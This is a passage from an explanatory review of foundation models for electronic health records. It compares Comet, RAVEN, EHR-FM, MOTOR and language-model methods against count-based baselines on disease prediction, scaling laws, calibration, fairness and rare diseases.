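| Complications and blood sugar after a new diabetes drug | 14 | 10 | Kidney disease moving from stage 2 to 3 in a year: 0.762, 0.710 |
| Complications after a drug for high blood pressure | 10 | 4 (2 ties) | Stroke in three years: 0.840, 0.867 |
| Diagnoses after a drug for high cholesterol or other blood fats (hyperlipidaemia) | 8 | 0 | Heart attack in a year: 0.809, 0.855 |
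| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 5 | 4 | Heart failure: 0.827, 0.788 |
| New disease within two years | 6 | 1 | Dementia: 0.921, 0.933 |
| Which of several similar diseases a patient has | 18 | 18 | Pancreatic cancer: 0.818, 0.481 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 1 | 0.770, 0.717 |
| Number of visits in a year | 3 | 3 | Office visits, average error: 1.71, 2.36 |
| Length of hospital stay | 3 | 3 | Average error: 2.9 days, 3.3 days |
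| Value of a laboratory test | 4 | 0 | Haemoglobin A1c, average error: 1.21 points, 1.05 points |

Comet-L was ahead on 44 of these 72 comparisons, but 18 of the wins come from telling similar diseases apart. Without those 18, it was ahead on 26 of 54. In the 18 comparisons, every test patient later received one of nine related diagnoses, such as diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The baselines were trained to pick out future patients with one disease, for example pancreatic cancer, from a much broader population, and most baselines did little better than guessing within the narrow group. A baseline trained to distinguish the nine diseases would have been a harder test.

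Waxler and colleagues can't explain why Comet lost on all eight tasks for patients treated for high cholesterol. The reason may be the outcomes being predicted rather than the patients. All eight tasks concern the heart and blood vessels, and Comet-L also did poorly on such outcomes after new drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. Across the three groups of patients, it was ahead on only one of 16 tasks that involved heart attack, stroke, heart failure or diseased arteries, and tied on another. It was ahead on ten of the 12 tasks about damage to the kidneys, nerves or eyes.

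Comet also did worse relative to the baselines at longer time horizons. Waxler and colleagues predicted 14 of the complications at both one and three years, and for 13 of them Comet-L compared less favourably with the baselines at three years. Errors may build up as a simulation goes on. The researchers also discarded simulations that reached the token limit too early, and simulations are more likely to do so over three years.

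For new disease, Comet-L had the higher AUROC only for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but it had the higher AUPRC for all six diseases. AUPRC is less sensitive to the sampling error in the model's simulations. For alcohol use disorder, Comet-L's AUPRC was 0.072 compared with 0.027, even though its AUROC was lower. A clinic that can follow up only a few patients might therefore prefer Comet, while a screening programme that must miss as few cases as possible might not.

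The baselines could probably have been stronger. Most were XGBoost models that received a count of each token in Comet's vocabulary. Because all tests share the same ten result tokens, the counts might show that a patient had four A1c tests and 30 test results in the ninth bin, but not whether any of those results were for A1c. Splitting drug and diagnosis codes into pieces creates a similar ambiguity. Counting whole codes, and each test together with its result, would have preserved this information.

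The supervised transformers kept the order of the tokens, but Waxler and colleagues trained them for only some of the tasks, each on 1.28 million examples. The researchers did not determine how much of Comet's advantage comes from pretraining or how much of it a supervised transformer could match with more computation.

Even so, Comet's results are impressive for a model that had no labelled examples. Simulation reduces its accuracy most on laboratory values, because Comet predicts a bin and the researchers then draw a random value from within it. This adds error that a supervised model doesn't have.

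### Who was in Comet's test set?

Comet's developers assigned patients to the training and test sets at random and didn't hold out any health systems, so the 11.8 million test patients come from the same 310 systems as the training patients. The training set will often include many other patients from a test patient's hospital, whose records reflect that hospital's ordering and coding habits. The results therefore don't show how well Comet would work in a health system outside its training data.

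That matters less for Epic's plans than it would for a public model, because only health systems that contribute to Cosmos can use Epic's model. But those systems will use it on future patients, and the test doesn't cover that either, because the training and test records both span 2012 to 2025. Waxler and colleagues leave a test on later years to future work.

Comet has other limits too. Its coded records have the usual gaps and errors, and its training data exclude children. It doesn't use vital signs, clinical notes or images, and it uses only the latest part of a long history.

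Epic has since addressed some of this. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a larger successor that can take in longer histories, covers children and predicts deaths.

### Why do the fitted laws disagree?

A third set of exponents comes from EHR-FM, a record model for predicting cancer and cardiovascular disease. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, trained it on records from Taiwan and the United States that together contain 9.5 billion tokens. They used the same method as the other two teams and found *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.69. The three fits give different advice to a team that has ten times as much computation to spend:

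| Fit | Parameters should grow by | Training tokens should grow by |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC models | 3.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Comet | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| EHR-FM | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |

The gap widens as computation increases. With a thousand times the computation, the recommended model size is 36 times as large under Comet's fit and about ten times as large under EHR-FM's.

The fits also give different best model sizes for the same training budget. Comet-M and one of the EHR-FM models each took about 2 × 10^20 arithmetic operations to train. At that budget, the best size is 119 million parameters under Comet's fit and 1 billion under EHR-FM's, but it grows more slowly with the budget under EHR-FM's fit.

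Some of this may come from how the teams trained their models. Waxler and colleagues found that a record model needs about 1,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 usually recommended for language models. They suggest that the nature of medical events may explain the high ratio in the earlier MIMIC study. But *Curiosity-0826-4B* reports that Epic has cut its own ratio to about 75 with better training settings and code. A model with 4 billion parameters would then need 300 billion tokens instead of 4 trillion. Inefficient training therefore seems to explain most of the high ratio that had been attributed to medical data.

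Vocabulary probably matters as well. EHR-FM gives every code its own token, for a vocabulary of 225,568 tokens, while Comet builds its codes from 7,105. On average, each token appears about 42,000 times in EHR-FM's data and 21 million times in Comet's. Many of EHR-FM's codes must be rare, and a model needs a lot of data to learn what a rare code means. This could explain why, under EHR-FM's fit, most of any extra computation should go to more training tokens.

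A large vocabulary also makes it harder to say how large a model is, because a network stores a list of parameters for each token. With 768 parameters per token, as in the two smaller Comet models, EHR-FM's vocabulary would take up 173 million parameters. That is more than the 160 million stated for its smallest model, so the stated sizes may leave some of these parameters out. Comet's vocabulary takes up about 5 million. If one team counts these parameters and another doesn't, their exponents will differ even if their models behave the same way.

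The exponents are also less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Each of Comet's is the slope of a line through four points, one per budget. Nobody has varied the vocabulary, the patients and the training settings one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. A hospital group planning to train its own model would do better to run a few small experiments on its own data than to use a published ratio.

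### What happens when the data run out?

At most hospitals, the number of patients will limit model training before computing power does. Gao and colleagues studied this situation with RAVEN, the New York University model that predicts a patient's whole next visit at once. They treated computing power as unlimited and trained more than 80 models, from 0.69 million to 849 million parameters, on 10%, 25%, 50% or all of about 900,000 patients. They trained each model for 10 to 20 passes through its data, until the loss on held-out patients stopped improving.

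With a fixed group of patients, the loss fell as RAVEN's models grew and then rose again. The best size was 47 million parameters for each of the smaller groups and 144 million for the full one. The largest models had all the training they could use, but they overfitted, learning details of the training patients that don't apply to anyone else. The parabolas from the scaling-law experiments look similar, but there the largest models do badly because the compute budget runs out before they have had enough training.

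Gao and colleagues then predicted new cases of seven diseases, including dementia, heart failure and pancreatic cancer, excluding cases that appeared within a year. Data from more patients clearly improved the predictions. Going from 10% to 100% of the data, with the best model size for each amount of data, raised average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.780 for predictions two years ahead and from 0.723 to 0.752 for five years.

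Increasing model size helped much less than adding patients. With all the patients, going from 0.69 million to 2.8 million parameters raised the five-year AUROC from 0.706 to 0.748. The 144-million-parameter model, about 50 times as large, reached only 0.752, and still larger models did no better. For a health system like this one, having ten times as many patients would improve prediction more than using ten times as many parameters.

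Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models might still help. When they gave repeated diagnoses less weight in training, the loss on the full dataset kept falling as the models grew. But the models' disease predictions did not improve past 144 million parameters.

RAVEN also did well against a model trained with labels. Gao and colleagues pretrained a BERT model on the same patients and fine-tuned it separately for each disease and time horizon. At two years, RAVEN had an average AUROC of 0.780 without labels, compared with BERT's 0.767. At five years, RAVEN had 0.752 and BERT had 0.757. BERT had the higher average AUPRC at both horizons, with 0.046 to RAVEN's 0.040 at two years and 0.136 to 0.116 at five. RAVEN was much better for dementia, and BERT was better for heart attacks, heart failure and two other diseases at both horizons.

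RAVEN also did better than simple supervised models that used age, sex, race and how often the patient had used the health system. It beat them in 73 of 88 groups defined by disease, time horizon, age and sex, so its predictions reflected more than those four factors. But the simple models didn't include counts of individual codes, which would have made them much harder to beat.

Comet had more training data per parameter, which probably explains why it kept improving at sizes where other models had stopped. Comet-L had 136 unique training tokens per parameter, while the MIMIC models stopped improving at about ten tokens per parameter. That threshold isn't universal, because the largest EHR-FM model, with 2.4 billion parameters, had only three or four tokens per parameter and still did slightly better on American patients than the 1-billion-parameter version. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned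 it on a large labelled dataset, which may have compensated for the shortage of training tokens.

### From lower loss to better care

A lower loss means a model predicts the average token better. Most tokens have little to do with any particular disease, so the loss can fall without the model predicting that disease more accurately. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, found an example in insurance claims from 32 Japanese hospitals. They pretrained five models on claims from 1.6 million patients to fill in the 15% of tokens that were hidden. They then fine-tuned each model on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients to predict two diagnoses and two new prescriptions within a year.

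| Parameters | Pretraining time (hours) | Loss | Best size for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 14 | 8.22 | |
| 4.7 million | 25 | 7.88 | |
| 11 million | 54 | 6.10 | Starting amlodipine or pregabalin |
| 32 million | 107 | 5.93 | High blood pressure, chronic kidney disease (32 or 101 million) |
| 101 million | 232 | 5.74 | High blood pressure, chronic kidney disease (32 or 101 million) |

The loss fell with every increase in model size, but predictions on the two drug tasks stopped improving at 11 million parameters. The largest model took an extra 178 hours of computing and did no better on them. Aratake and colleagues think prescriptions are easier to learn because doctors follow guidelines, while the onset of a disease depends on processes that the record only partly captures.

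That is plausible, but four outcomes are too few to establish it. Amlodipine treats high blood pressure, so one of the "drug" tasks is closely related to one of the "disease" tasks. The loss also includes the error in predicting the patient's age at each event, which may account for part of the larger models' improvement. For each outcome, the best of the five models had a higher AUPRC than LightGBM, but choosing the best of five favors the pretrained models, so this result is weaker than it sounds.

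EHR-FM shows how the gains from size compare with other gains. For American patients, Sun and colleagues report these average AUROCs over 11 diseases:

| Model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.858 |
| Transformer with 160 million parameters, no pretraining | 0.884 |
| The same size, with pretraining | 0.901 |
| 1 billion parameters, with pretraining | 0.915 |
| 2.4 billion parameters, with pretraining | 0.922 |

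Switching from LightGBM to a small pretrained transformer added 0.043, and making that transformer 15 times as large added another 0.021. For Taiwanese patients, the larger models didn't improve AUROC, though average AUPRC rose from 0.715 to 0.757.

Sun and colleagues also report the share of future cases each model finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the people who stay free of the disease. For breast cancer in the American data, the smallest model found 32.6% of cases and the largest 37.6%. If 110 out of 10,000 people were to develop breast cancer, the smallest model would find 36 of them and the largest 41, each with about 99 false alarms. For kidney cancer, the largest model found slightly fewer cases than the smallest.

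Finding five more cases of breast cancer early could well justify a larger model if it leads to better treatment, but accuracy alone can't establish that. In 27 of the 100 cases that RAVEN ranked highest for heart failure, the patient developed it within the two-year test, compared with 1.1% of all cases. A doctor who could offer those patients a cheap and safe preventive treatment might find the ranking useful. The 73 false alarms would matter more if the next step were an invasive test.

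A doctor would also need to know a patient's actual risk, which RAVEN's raw scores estimate poorly. Gao and colleagues found that the scores did worse than assigning every patient the average risk. A simple correction cut the average calibration error at two years from 1.3 percentage points to less than 0.1, but it was fitted to labelled patients, so a hospital that wants absolute risks still needs some labels.

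For most diseases in the test of similar diseases, Comet-L gave more than half of the patients a risk of at least 10% for the correct disease by the start of the visit at which they were diagnosed. It often flagged more than a quarter of them weeks earlier. Waxler and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether Comet predicted the diseases before doctors suspected them or relied on tests that the doctors had already ordered. A warning about pancreatic cancer, for example, adds very little if the patient's record already includes a scan for it.

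## Do pretrained record models beat simpler models at the same hospital?

Pretrained record models usually predict better than simpler models when few labelled patients are available. With tens of thousands of labels, most pretrained models do no better than a count-based model. In a large benchmark at Columbia University, the strongest pretrained model still ranked patients better on 11 of 14 outcomes, mostly by a few hundredths of AUROC. The size of that lead depends heavily on how carefully researchers build the simpler model.

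### Turning a record into counts

Our invented patient had a diabetes diagnosis and a metformin prescription in March, then chest pain, a CT scan and a suspected embolism in November. Suppose she returns to hospital the following June and a doctor wants to estimate her risk of a heart attack within a year.

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, give a simple recipe (they are a different team from the one behind RAVEN). They group every diagnosis and drug code into one of 388 broad categories, then count how often each category occurs in the last 365 days and how often it occurs before that. Her record becomes:

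| Category | Last 365 days | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 |
| Diabetes drugs | 0 | 1 |
| Symptoms of the heart and lungs | 1 | 0 |
| Diseases of the lung's blood vessels | 1 | 0 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0 | 0 |
| 383 other categories | 0 | 0 |

That makes 776 numbers, nearly all zero. This method covers only diagnoses and drugs, so it leaves out her blood sugar result and CT scan. It also omits the order of events within each window.

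Gradient-boosted trees turn these numbers into a risk by starting from the average risk and adding small corrections. In the data that Gao, Wolpin and colleagues used, 7.1% of patients had a first heart attack diagnosis within a year, which is −2.57 on the log-odds scale of logistic regression. Suppose one tree subtracts 0.2 because she has no recent code for ischaemic heart disease, another adds 0.4 for her recent chest symptoms, and a third adds 0.3 for diabetes. The total is −2.07, a risk of 11%. A real model adds up hundreds of trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

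The method works well because a few recent codes often contain most of the useful information. In Gao, Wolpin and colleagues' models for four outcomes, the five most influential inputs for each outcome all came from the last year. For heart attack, the top two were ischaemic heart disease and beta-blocker prescriptions. If recent codes like these account for most of the risk, modelling the exact order of events over decades adds little. Grouping the codes also helped on every outcome, because a tree has too few examples of a rare code to learn from.

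### EHRSHOT and its rerun

The standard way to compare the two kinds of model when few labelled examples are available comes from *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023). The dataset holds the records of 6,739 Stanford patients and defines 15 outcomes: three about hospital stays, five abnormal laboratory results, six new diagnoses and one set of chest X-ray findings. Wornow and colleagues pretrained a record model called CLMBR, a transformer with 141 million parameters, to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They then fitted a logistic regression to its outputs and compared it with LightGBM trained on counts of medical codes.

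For each outcome, the researchers trained both models on *k* examples with the outcome and *k* without it, where *k* ran from 1 to 128. They used another *k* of each to choose settings, then scored both models on the whole test set. CLMBR had the higher average AUROC in all four groups of outcomes up to *k* = 64. Above that, the count-based model scored higher on new diagnoses.

Wornow and colleagues offer two explanations. First, learning to predict the next code may not prepare a model well for predicting a disease up to a year ahead. Second, if a few codes point strongly to a diagnosis, trees can use them directly, while a linear probe has to recover them from a general summary of the patient.

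Balanced samples understate how many visits a hospital would have to label. Only about 4% of the training examples for lupus are positive, so a hospital would have to label about 1,600 visits to find the 64 positives in a balanced sample of 128. If it labelled 128 visits at random, it would find about five. The test set also has few cases of rare diseases, with only 13 patients who developed coeliac disease.

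Two years later, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues reran eight of the outcomes using one label per patient. Besides counts and CLMBR, they tested a pipeline in which one language model summarises the record and a second, smaller one predicts the outcome from the summary. They tried two classifiers, LightGBM and TabPFN, with counts and with CLMBR, and reported the better one for each. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables, pretrained on millions of synthetic classification problems. It takes a table of labelled patients and the new patient, and predicts in one pass without further training.

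These are the AUROCs when they used each patient's earliest label:

| Outcome | Counts | CLMBR | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of at least 7 days | **0.816** | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | **0.8440** | 0.8254 | 0.8436 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | **0.776** |
| Pancreatic cancer | **0.917** | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| High blood pressure | **0.729** | 0.703 | 0.682 |
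| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | **0.770** |
| High cholesterol or other blood fats | **0.732** | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | **0.837** |

Models using counts did best on five outcomes, the language models on three and CLMBR on none. The first two were nearly tied, since the count models led on intensive care by only 0.0004 and led on long stays only with TabPFN. With LightGBM alone, the count models and the language models would have led on four outcomes each.

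Counts beat CLMBR on seven of eight outcomes, which looks like a clearer result, but the choice of classifier had a large effect. For intensive care, CLMBR's outputs gave an AUROC of 0.746 with LightGBM and 0.825 with TabPFN, a difference four times CLMBR's deficit against counts. Each split in a LightGBM tree uses one column, which suits counts of named categories. It may suit CLMBR's outputs less well, because information about a disease can be spread over hundreds of columns. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues didn't report results for logistic regression, which EHRSHOT had used.

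Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, did use logistic regression and got a different result. They tested all 15 EHRSHOT outcomes and kept more than one visit per patient. With all the training labels, CLMBR's average AUROC was 0.725, ahead of a LightGBM model with counts from several time windows. CLMBR did best on the three outcomes about hospital stays, where pretraining had already trained it to predict the next event in a visit. So the rerun shows that counts can beat CLMBR on EHRSHOT, but the ranking changes with the classifier, the outcomes and the choice of visits.

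### Six record models at Columbia

EHRSHOT tests one record model on a few thousand patients. The benchmark by Jeanselme and colleagues, first called FoMoH, covers six and uses far more data. The researchers pretrained each model from scratch twice, once on 4.0 million patients at Columbia and once on 291,702 patients in MIMIC-IV. All six have about 120 million parameters and summarise a patient in 768 numbers. They then fitted linear probes on 100 to 100,000 labelled examples and tested the probes on up to 50,000 examples from other patients at the same institution.

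The researchers predict 14 outcomes at Columbia: death in hospital, readmission, long stays and 11 diseases. They predict six in MIMIC, because it covers only emergency and intensive care patients. For each disease, they include only patients already at risk. The pancreatic cancer test, for example, includes only patients with a symptom or related diagnosis that could point to the cancer. Predicting disease among at-risk patients is closer to how a doctor would use the prediction, and harder than telling sick patients from healthy ones.

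The researchers compare the record models with four supervised baselines. Two of them, logistic regression and LightGBM, use age and the total count of each event. The other two, logistic regression and XGBoost, use a much more detailed table. For each laboratory test, that table holds the count, sum, sum of squares, minimum and maximum over the last 1, 7, 30 and 365 days and over the whole record. Our patient's A1c would therefore fill 25 columns instead of none. The researchers report the best of the four baselines for each outcome.

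The next table gives each model's average rank with 100,000 labels, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Each cell lists the rank for Columbia first, then MIMIC. "Discrimination" means AUROC, and "fairness" means small differences in performance between patient groups. LLaMA and Mamba here are network designs trained only on health records.

| Model | Pretraining task | Discrimination | Calibration | Fairness |
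|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | Time until each event | 1.8, 1.3 | 4.7, 4.7 | 3.2, 3.1 |
| CEHR-GPT | Next token | 3.4, 2.0 | 2.9, 4.2 | 3.7, 3.6 |
| Best baseline | None | 3.6, 4.3 | 3.0, 4.7 | 6.1, 6.3 |
| LLaMA | Next token | 3.8, 4.0 | 3.0, 2.8 | 3.8, 3.7 |
| Mamba | Next token | 3.9, 4.5 | 3.4, 3.0 | 3.3, 3.8 |
| CEHR-BERT | Hidden codes | 4.7, 5.0 | 4.6, 3.8 | 3.9, 3.7 |
| CORE-BEHRT | Hidden codes | 6.9, 6.8 | 6.4, 4.8 | 4.0, 3.9 |

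Pretraining alone did not guarantee better rankings. At Columbia, MOTOR beat the best baseline on 11 of 14 outcomes, CEHR-GPT on eight, LLaMA on six, Mamba and CEHR-BERT on five each, and CORE-BEHRT on only one. MOTOR's lead may come from its objective, since it learns when events happen as well as which ones. But it also differs from the others in its tokens and in how it represents time, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

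These are MOTOR's AUROCs at Columbia, next to the best baseline and to LightGBM with age and simple counts:

| Outcome | MOTOR | Best baseline | LightGBM, simple counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 0.853 | 0.829 | 0.808 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.780 | 0.765 | 0.746 |
| Heart attack | 0.845 | 0.828 | 0.772 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.850 |
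| Type 2 diabetes | 0.809 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| High blood pressure | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.701 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.749 | 0.707 | 0.674 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.660 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.673 |
| Lupus | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.698 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.789 | 0.581 | 0.566 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.619 | 0.720 | 0.491 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.759 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

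With a small training set, MOTOR's average AUROC at Columbia was 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the baseline. With 100,000 labels, the gap halved, to 0.79 against 0.76. The other five record models scored between 0.59 and 0.64 with few labels, about the same as the baseline, so MOTOR accounts for most of the label efficiency in this benchmark. MOTOR with few labels still ranked patients less well than the baseline with many, so pretraining reduces the need for labels but does not remove it.

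### Calibration and fairness

With 100,000 labels, differences in calibration are mostly too small to matter. Jeanselme and colleagues measure calibration by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and averaging the gap between predicted and observed risk. At Columbia, that gap averaged one or two percentage points for every model. MOTOR's poor rank often reflects a difference of a fraction of a percentage point.

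With few labels, the differences are larger. At Columbia, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was eight percentage points for MOTOR and four for the best baseline. In MIMIC, the gaps were 11 and six points. When only 2% of patients have the outcome, an error of eight points makes a predicted risk nearly useless, even if the model ranks patients well. Correcting the risks takes more labels, but the record model was used because labels were scarce.

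Jeanselme and colleagues suspect that the pretraining objectives produce badly calibrated outputs. The probe seems more likely to cause most of the error. It fits 768 weights to very few patients, which easily leads to overconfident predictions, and the miscalibration largely disappears when the probe is trained on the same pretrained outputs with 100,000 labels. Schizophrenia is an exception, because even with all the available labels, MOTOR's predicted risks were off by about eight points and the baseline's by four.

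The baselines were the least fair models at both institutions. The researchers compared performance by sex, race and how often patients used the health system, and recorded the largest gap for each. The average gap at Columbia was 0.14 for the best baseline and 0.06 for MOTOR. For heart attack, the baseline's AUROC differed by 0.26 between groups with different levels of healthcare use, compared with 0.08 for MOTOR. Patients who rarely see a doctor have few codes to count, and a record model may predict better from those few codes because it has learned patterns from millions of other records.

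A small gap between groups can also mean that a model does badly for everyone. CORE-BEHRT beat the baselines on fairness but came last on discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk). MOTOR did well on both, which is better evidence of fairness. But the data on race are limited, because Columbia's records lack it for 62% of patients and the comparison covers only Black and White patients. For rare diseases, splitting the few cases into groups also makes the gaps very uncertain.

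### Are rare diseases the weak point?

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that record models perform poorly on conditions that affect fewer than 1% of patients. In their examples, ischaemic stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, even the best record model improved little on the baselines. They suggest that pretraining may discard information about such conditions, since a rare code adds almost nothing to the average loss.

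The explanation is plausible, but the AUROCs support it only weakly. MOTOR trailed the baseline on stroke by 0.006, which is within the margin of error, and in MIMIC it beat the baseline on stroke by 0.731 to 0.688. The leukaemia gap is larger but fragile. The winning baseline was a logistic regression on simple counts, and LightGBM scored 0.491 on the same inputs, no better than guessing. Judging by the reported errors, the leukaemia affects roughly one person in 1,000 in this cohort, so the test set would contain only about 50 cases. MOTOR had its largest lead on coeliac disease, which was about as rare.

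MOTOR's clearest loss was on schizophrenia, which was common in that test. All 3,270 patients had already had another psychotic disorder, and 636 were later diagnosed with schizophrenia. The choice of prediction date may have helped the simple model. The researchers set it 90 days before the diagnosis or, for patients without one, 90 days before the end of the record. The date therefore depends on what happened later, so the length and fullness of the record up to that point could help predict the outcome, and the simple model's total counts capture both directly.

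Very small training sets cause a separate problem for rare diseases. Unlike EHRSHOT, the Columbia benchmark keeps outcomes as rare as they are in the real data. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, a random sample of 100 labelled patients has a 90% chance of containing no cases. Neither a record model nor a count-based model can learn much from such a sample. For rare diseases, the number of labelled cases would be a more useful measure of training set size than the number of labelled patients.

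Fine-tuning didn't reliably help either. Jeanselme and colleagues fine-tuned three of the best record models on three outcomes where at least one of them had trailed the baseline, trying 15 combinations of learning rates with up to 100,000 labelled examples. At Columbia, fine-tuning didn't improve LLaMA's or MOTOR's predictions of stroke, and in MIMIC it made predictions of stroke and fatty liver disease worse. The models may have memorised the few cases, or pretraining may have given them too little to build on. Fine-tuning can work, though, since the EHR-FM models beat LightGBM that way.

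### How much depends on the baseline?

The Columbia results show that a weak baseline can easily exaggerate the value of pretraining. MOTOR's average AUROC lead is 0.067 over LightGBM with simple counts, but 0.029 over the best baseline. Some of the difference between these leads comes from picking the best of four baselines after seeing the results, but most comes from better features. For heart attack, replacing simple counts with the richer feature table raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.828 and cut MOTOR's lead from 0.073 to 0.017.

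*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that, on Columbia data, record models predicted cancer better three years ahead than XGBoost did one year ahead. But the XGBoost model in that comparison used only diagnoses.

Tuning probably favoured the baselines in the Columbia benchmark. The researchers tried 100 settings for each XGBoost model, but used the record models' originally published settings and tuned only one setting for the probes. Building the features and fitting the baselines took 11 days, compared with 1.5 days to pretrain MOTOR and 0.3 days to fit its probes. Simple counts are quick to compute, but building a detailed feature table for millions of patients takes a long time. A model is pretrained only once and can then be used for every outcome.

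The pretrained models and the baselines were each given at most 100,000 labels, although some of the Columbia outcomes had more than 2 million labelled records. A hospital that already had those labels would use them. Comet's baselines did well with up to 5 million labelled histories, which suggests that the baselines here might have caught up further with more labels.

The choice of comparison patients also affects the scores. The best AUROC for pancreatic cancer was 0.917 in the EHRSHOT rerun and 0.782 at Columbia, but the EHRSHOT test compares future cancer patients with hospital patients in general, while the Columbia test compares them with people who have similar symptoms. The gap therefore doesn't show that pancreatic cancer is easier to predict at Stanford.

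The small size of the record models probably didn't decide the outcome. Those in the benchmark have at most about 120 million parameters, far fewer than the largest Comet model. But Columbia's training set holds only 1.56 billion events, or about 13 per parameter for a model of that size, which is close to the ratio at which the MIMIC models stopped improving. RAVEN also gained little from extra size. A larger model trained only at Columbia might still do slightly better.

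### Foundation models for tables and text

A hospital can also keep the table of counts and replace the boosted trees with TabPFN, a pretrained tabular model. In the EHRSHOT rerun, TabPFN beat LightGBM on five of eight outcomes when both used counts, with its largest gains on pancreatic cancer and lupus. Newer versions handle much more data. According to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN 3 accepts up to a million training rows.

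Tree-based models still perform well on intensive care data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, while TabICL, a model similar to TabPFN, scored 0.800 and 0.771. TabICL scored higher on public diabetes and heart disease datasets, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

Language models are a stronger challenge to record models. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) wrote the coded record out as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Demirel and colleagues reproduced this approach, then added a step in which GPT-5 mini summarizes what matters for the predicted outcome before the text is turned into numbers. If the outcome is low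 sodium, for example, the summary might note that sodium has fallen over three tests and that the patient recently started a diuretic that can cause this.

| Average AUROC over 15 EHRSHOT outcomes | 10 examples with and 10 without the outcome | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLMBR | 0.597 | 0.725 |
| Record written out as text | 0.609 | 0.699 |
| Summary by a language model | 0.701 | 0.772 |

The summary did much better than CLMBR, even though GPT-5 mini had not been pretrained on Stanford's records. With few labels, GPT-5 mini's general medical knowledge partly replaces the examples that the classifier lacks. When the researchers removed the summary's interpretation and left only the facts, AUROC fell to 0.687 with ten examples of each kind, but barely changed with all the labels. With all the labels, CLMBR still did better on hospital stays (0.818 compared with 0.802).

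Demirel and colleagues also used language models to build a better table. GPT-5 mini processed the records of 40 patients and listed what to extract, and GPT-5.2 wrote a program that turned each record into a few hundred columns, such as the last three sodium results and the lowest in 90 days. With all the labels, XGBoost trained on these columns was the best method for predicting abnormal laboratory results. With ten examples of each kind, its average AUROC over all outcomes was only 0.616. The program runs without further calls to a language model, whereas writing a summary for every patient cost about $50 per outcome in this small dataset.

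Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, trained a language model directly on MIMIC. They wrote each record out as text, continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B on it, and fine-tuned the model for each outcome. They compared it with a transformer pretrained on the same patients' codes and with XGBoost:

| AUROC in MIMIC | XGBoost | Code transformer | Mistral-7B |
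|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.817 | 0.866 | 0.887 |
| Return to intensive care | 0.713 | 0.773 | 0.794 |
| Death in hospital | 0.868 | 0.911 | 0.932 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.742 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the words themselves helped by replacing each description with a new code token that Mistral had not seen in training. AUROC for death in intensive care dropped to 0.772, below that of XGBoost. Mistral's size alone therefore did not help, and the gain came from what it had learned about medical language. Mistral took 301 milliseconds per patient, compared with 9 for the code transformer and 0.2 for XGBoost, but this is still fast enough for most clinical uses.

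XGBoost lost on all four outcomes, but it had only the number of times each code appeared, with no time windows or test results. Mistral had the test results, and its predictions got worse when the researchers removed them. In the Columbia benchmark, where XGBoost could use values and time windows, the best baseline beat all six record models at predicting readmission in MIMIC, with an AUROC of 0.750. The two studies chose their patients differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but in the first study the simpler model had trailed both Mistral and the code transformer on the same outcome in the same hospital's data.

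## What happens when a record model is used unchanged at another hospital?

When researchers have used record models unchanged at another hospital, the models could usually still rank patients by risk, but they often lost their lead over simpler models trained at the new hospital. Most studies don't test whether a model transfers to external data. Guo, Arciniegas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies in *Systematic review of foundation models for structured electronic health records* and found that only 26%, or about 14, had done so.

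### Accuracy and advantage

These are two different losses, and a model can suffer one without the other. Suppose a record model and a count-based model have these AUROCs at three invented hospitals:

| | Record model | Count-based model trained on site |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, which pretrained the record model | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Hospital B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hospital C | 0.85 | 0.87 |

At Hospital B, the record model is much less accurate than at its original hospital, but so is the count-based model. The patients there may be harder to rank, and the record model is still the better choice. At Hospital C, the record model has lost no accuracy, but the count-based model is more accurate there. A study that reports only the record model's score would wrongly suggest that the model is a better choice for Hospital C than for Hospital B.

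Researchers also mean different things when they say that a model transfers. They use three kinds of test:

- **Later years at the same hospital.** Researchers train a model on old records and test it on newer ones.
- **A new hospital with local labels.** The pretrained weights stay fixed, but researchers train a new classifier on the new hospital's labelled patients.
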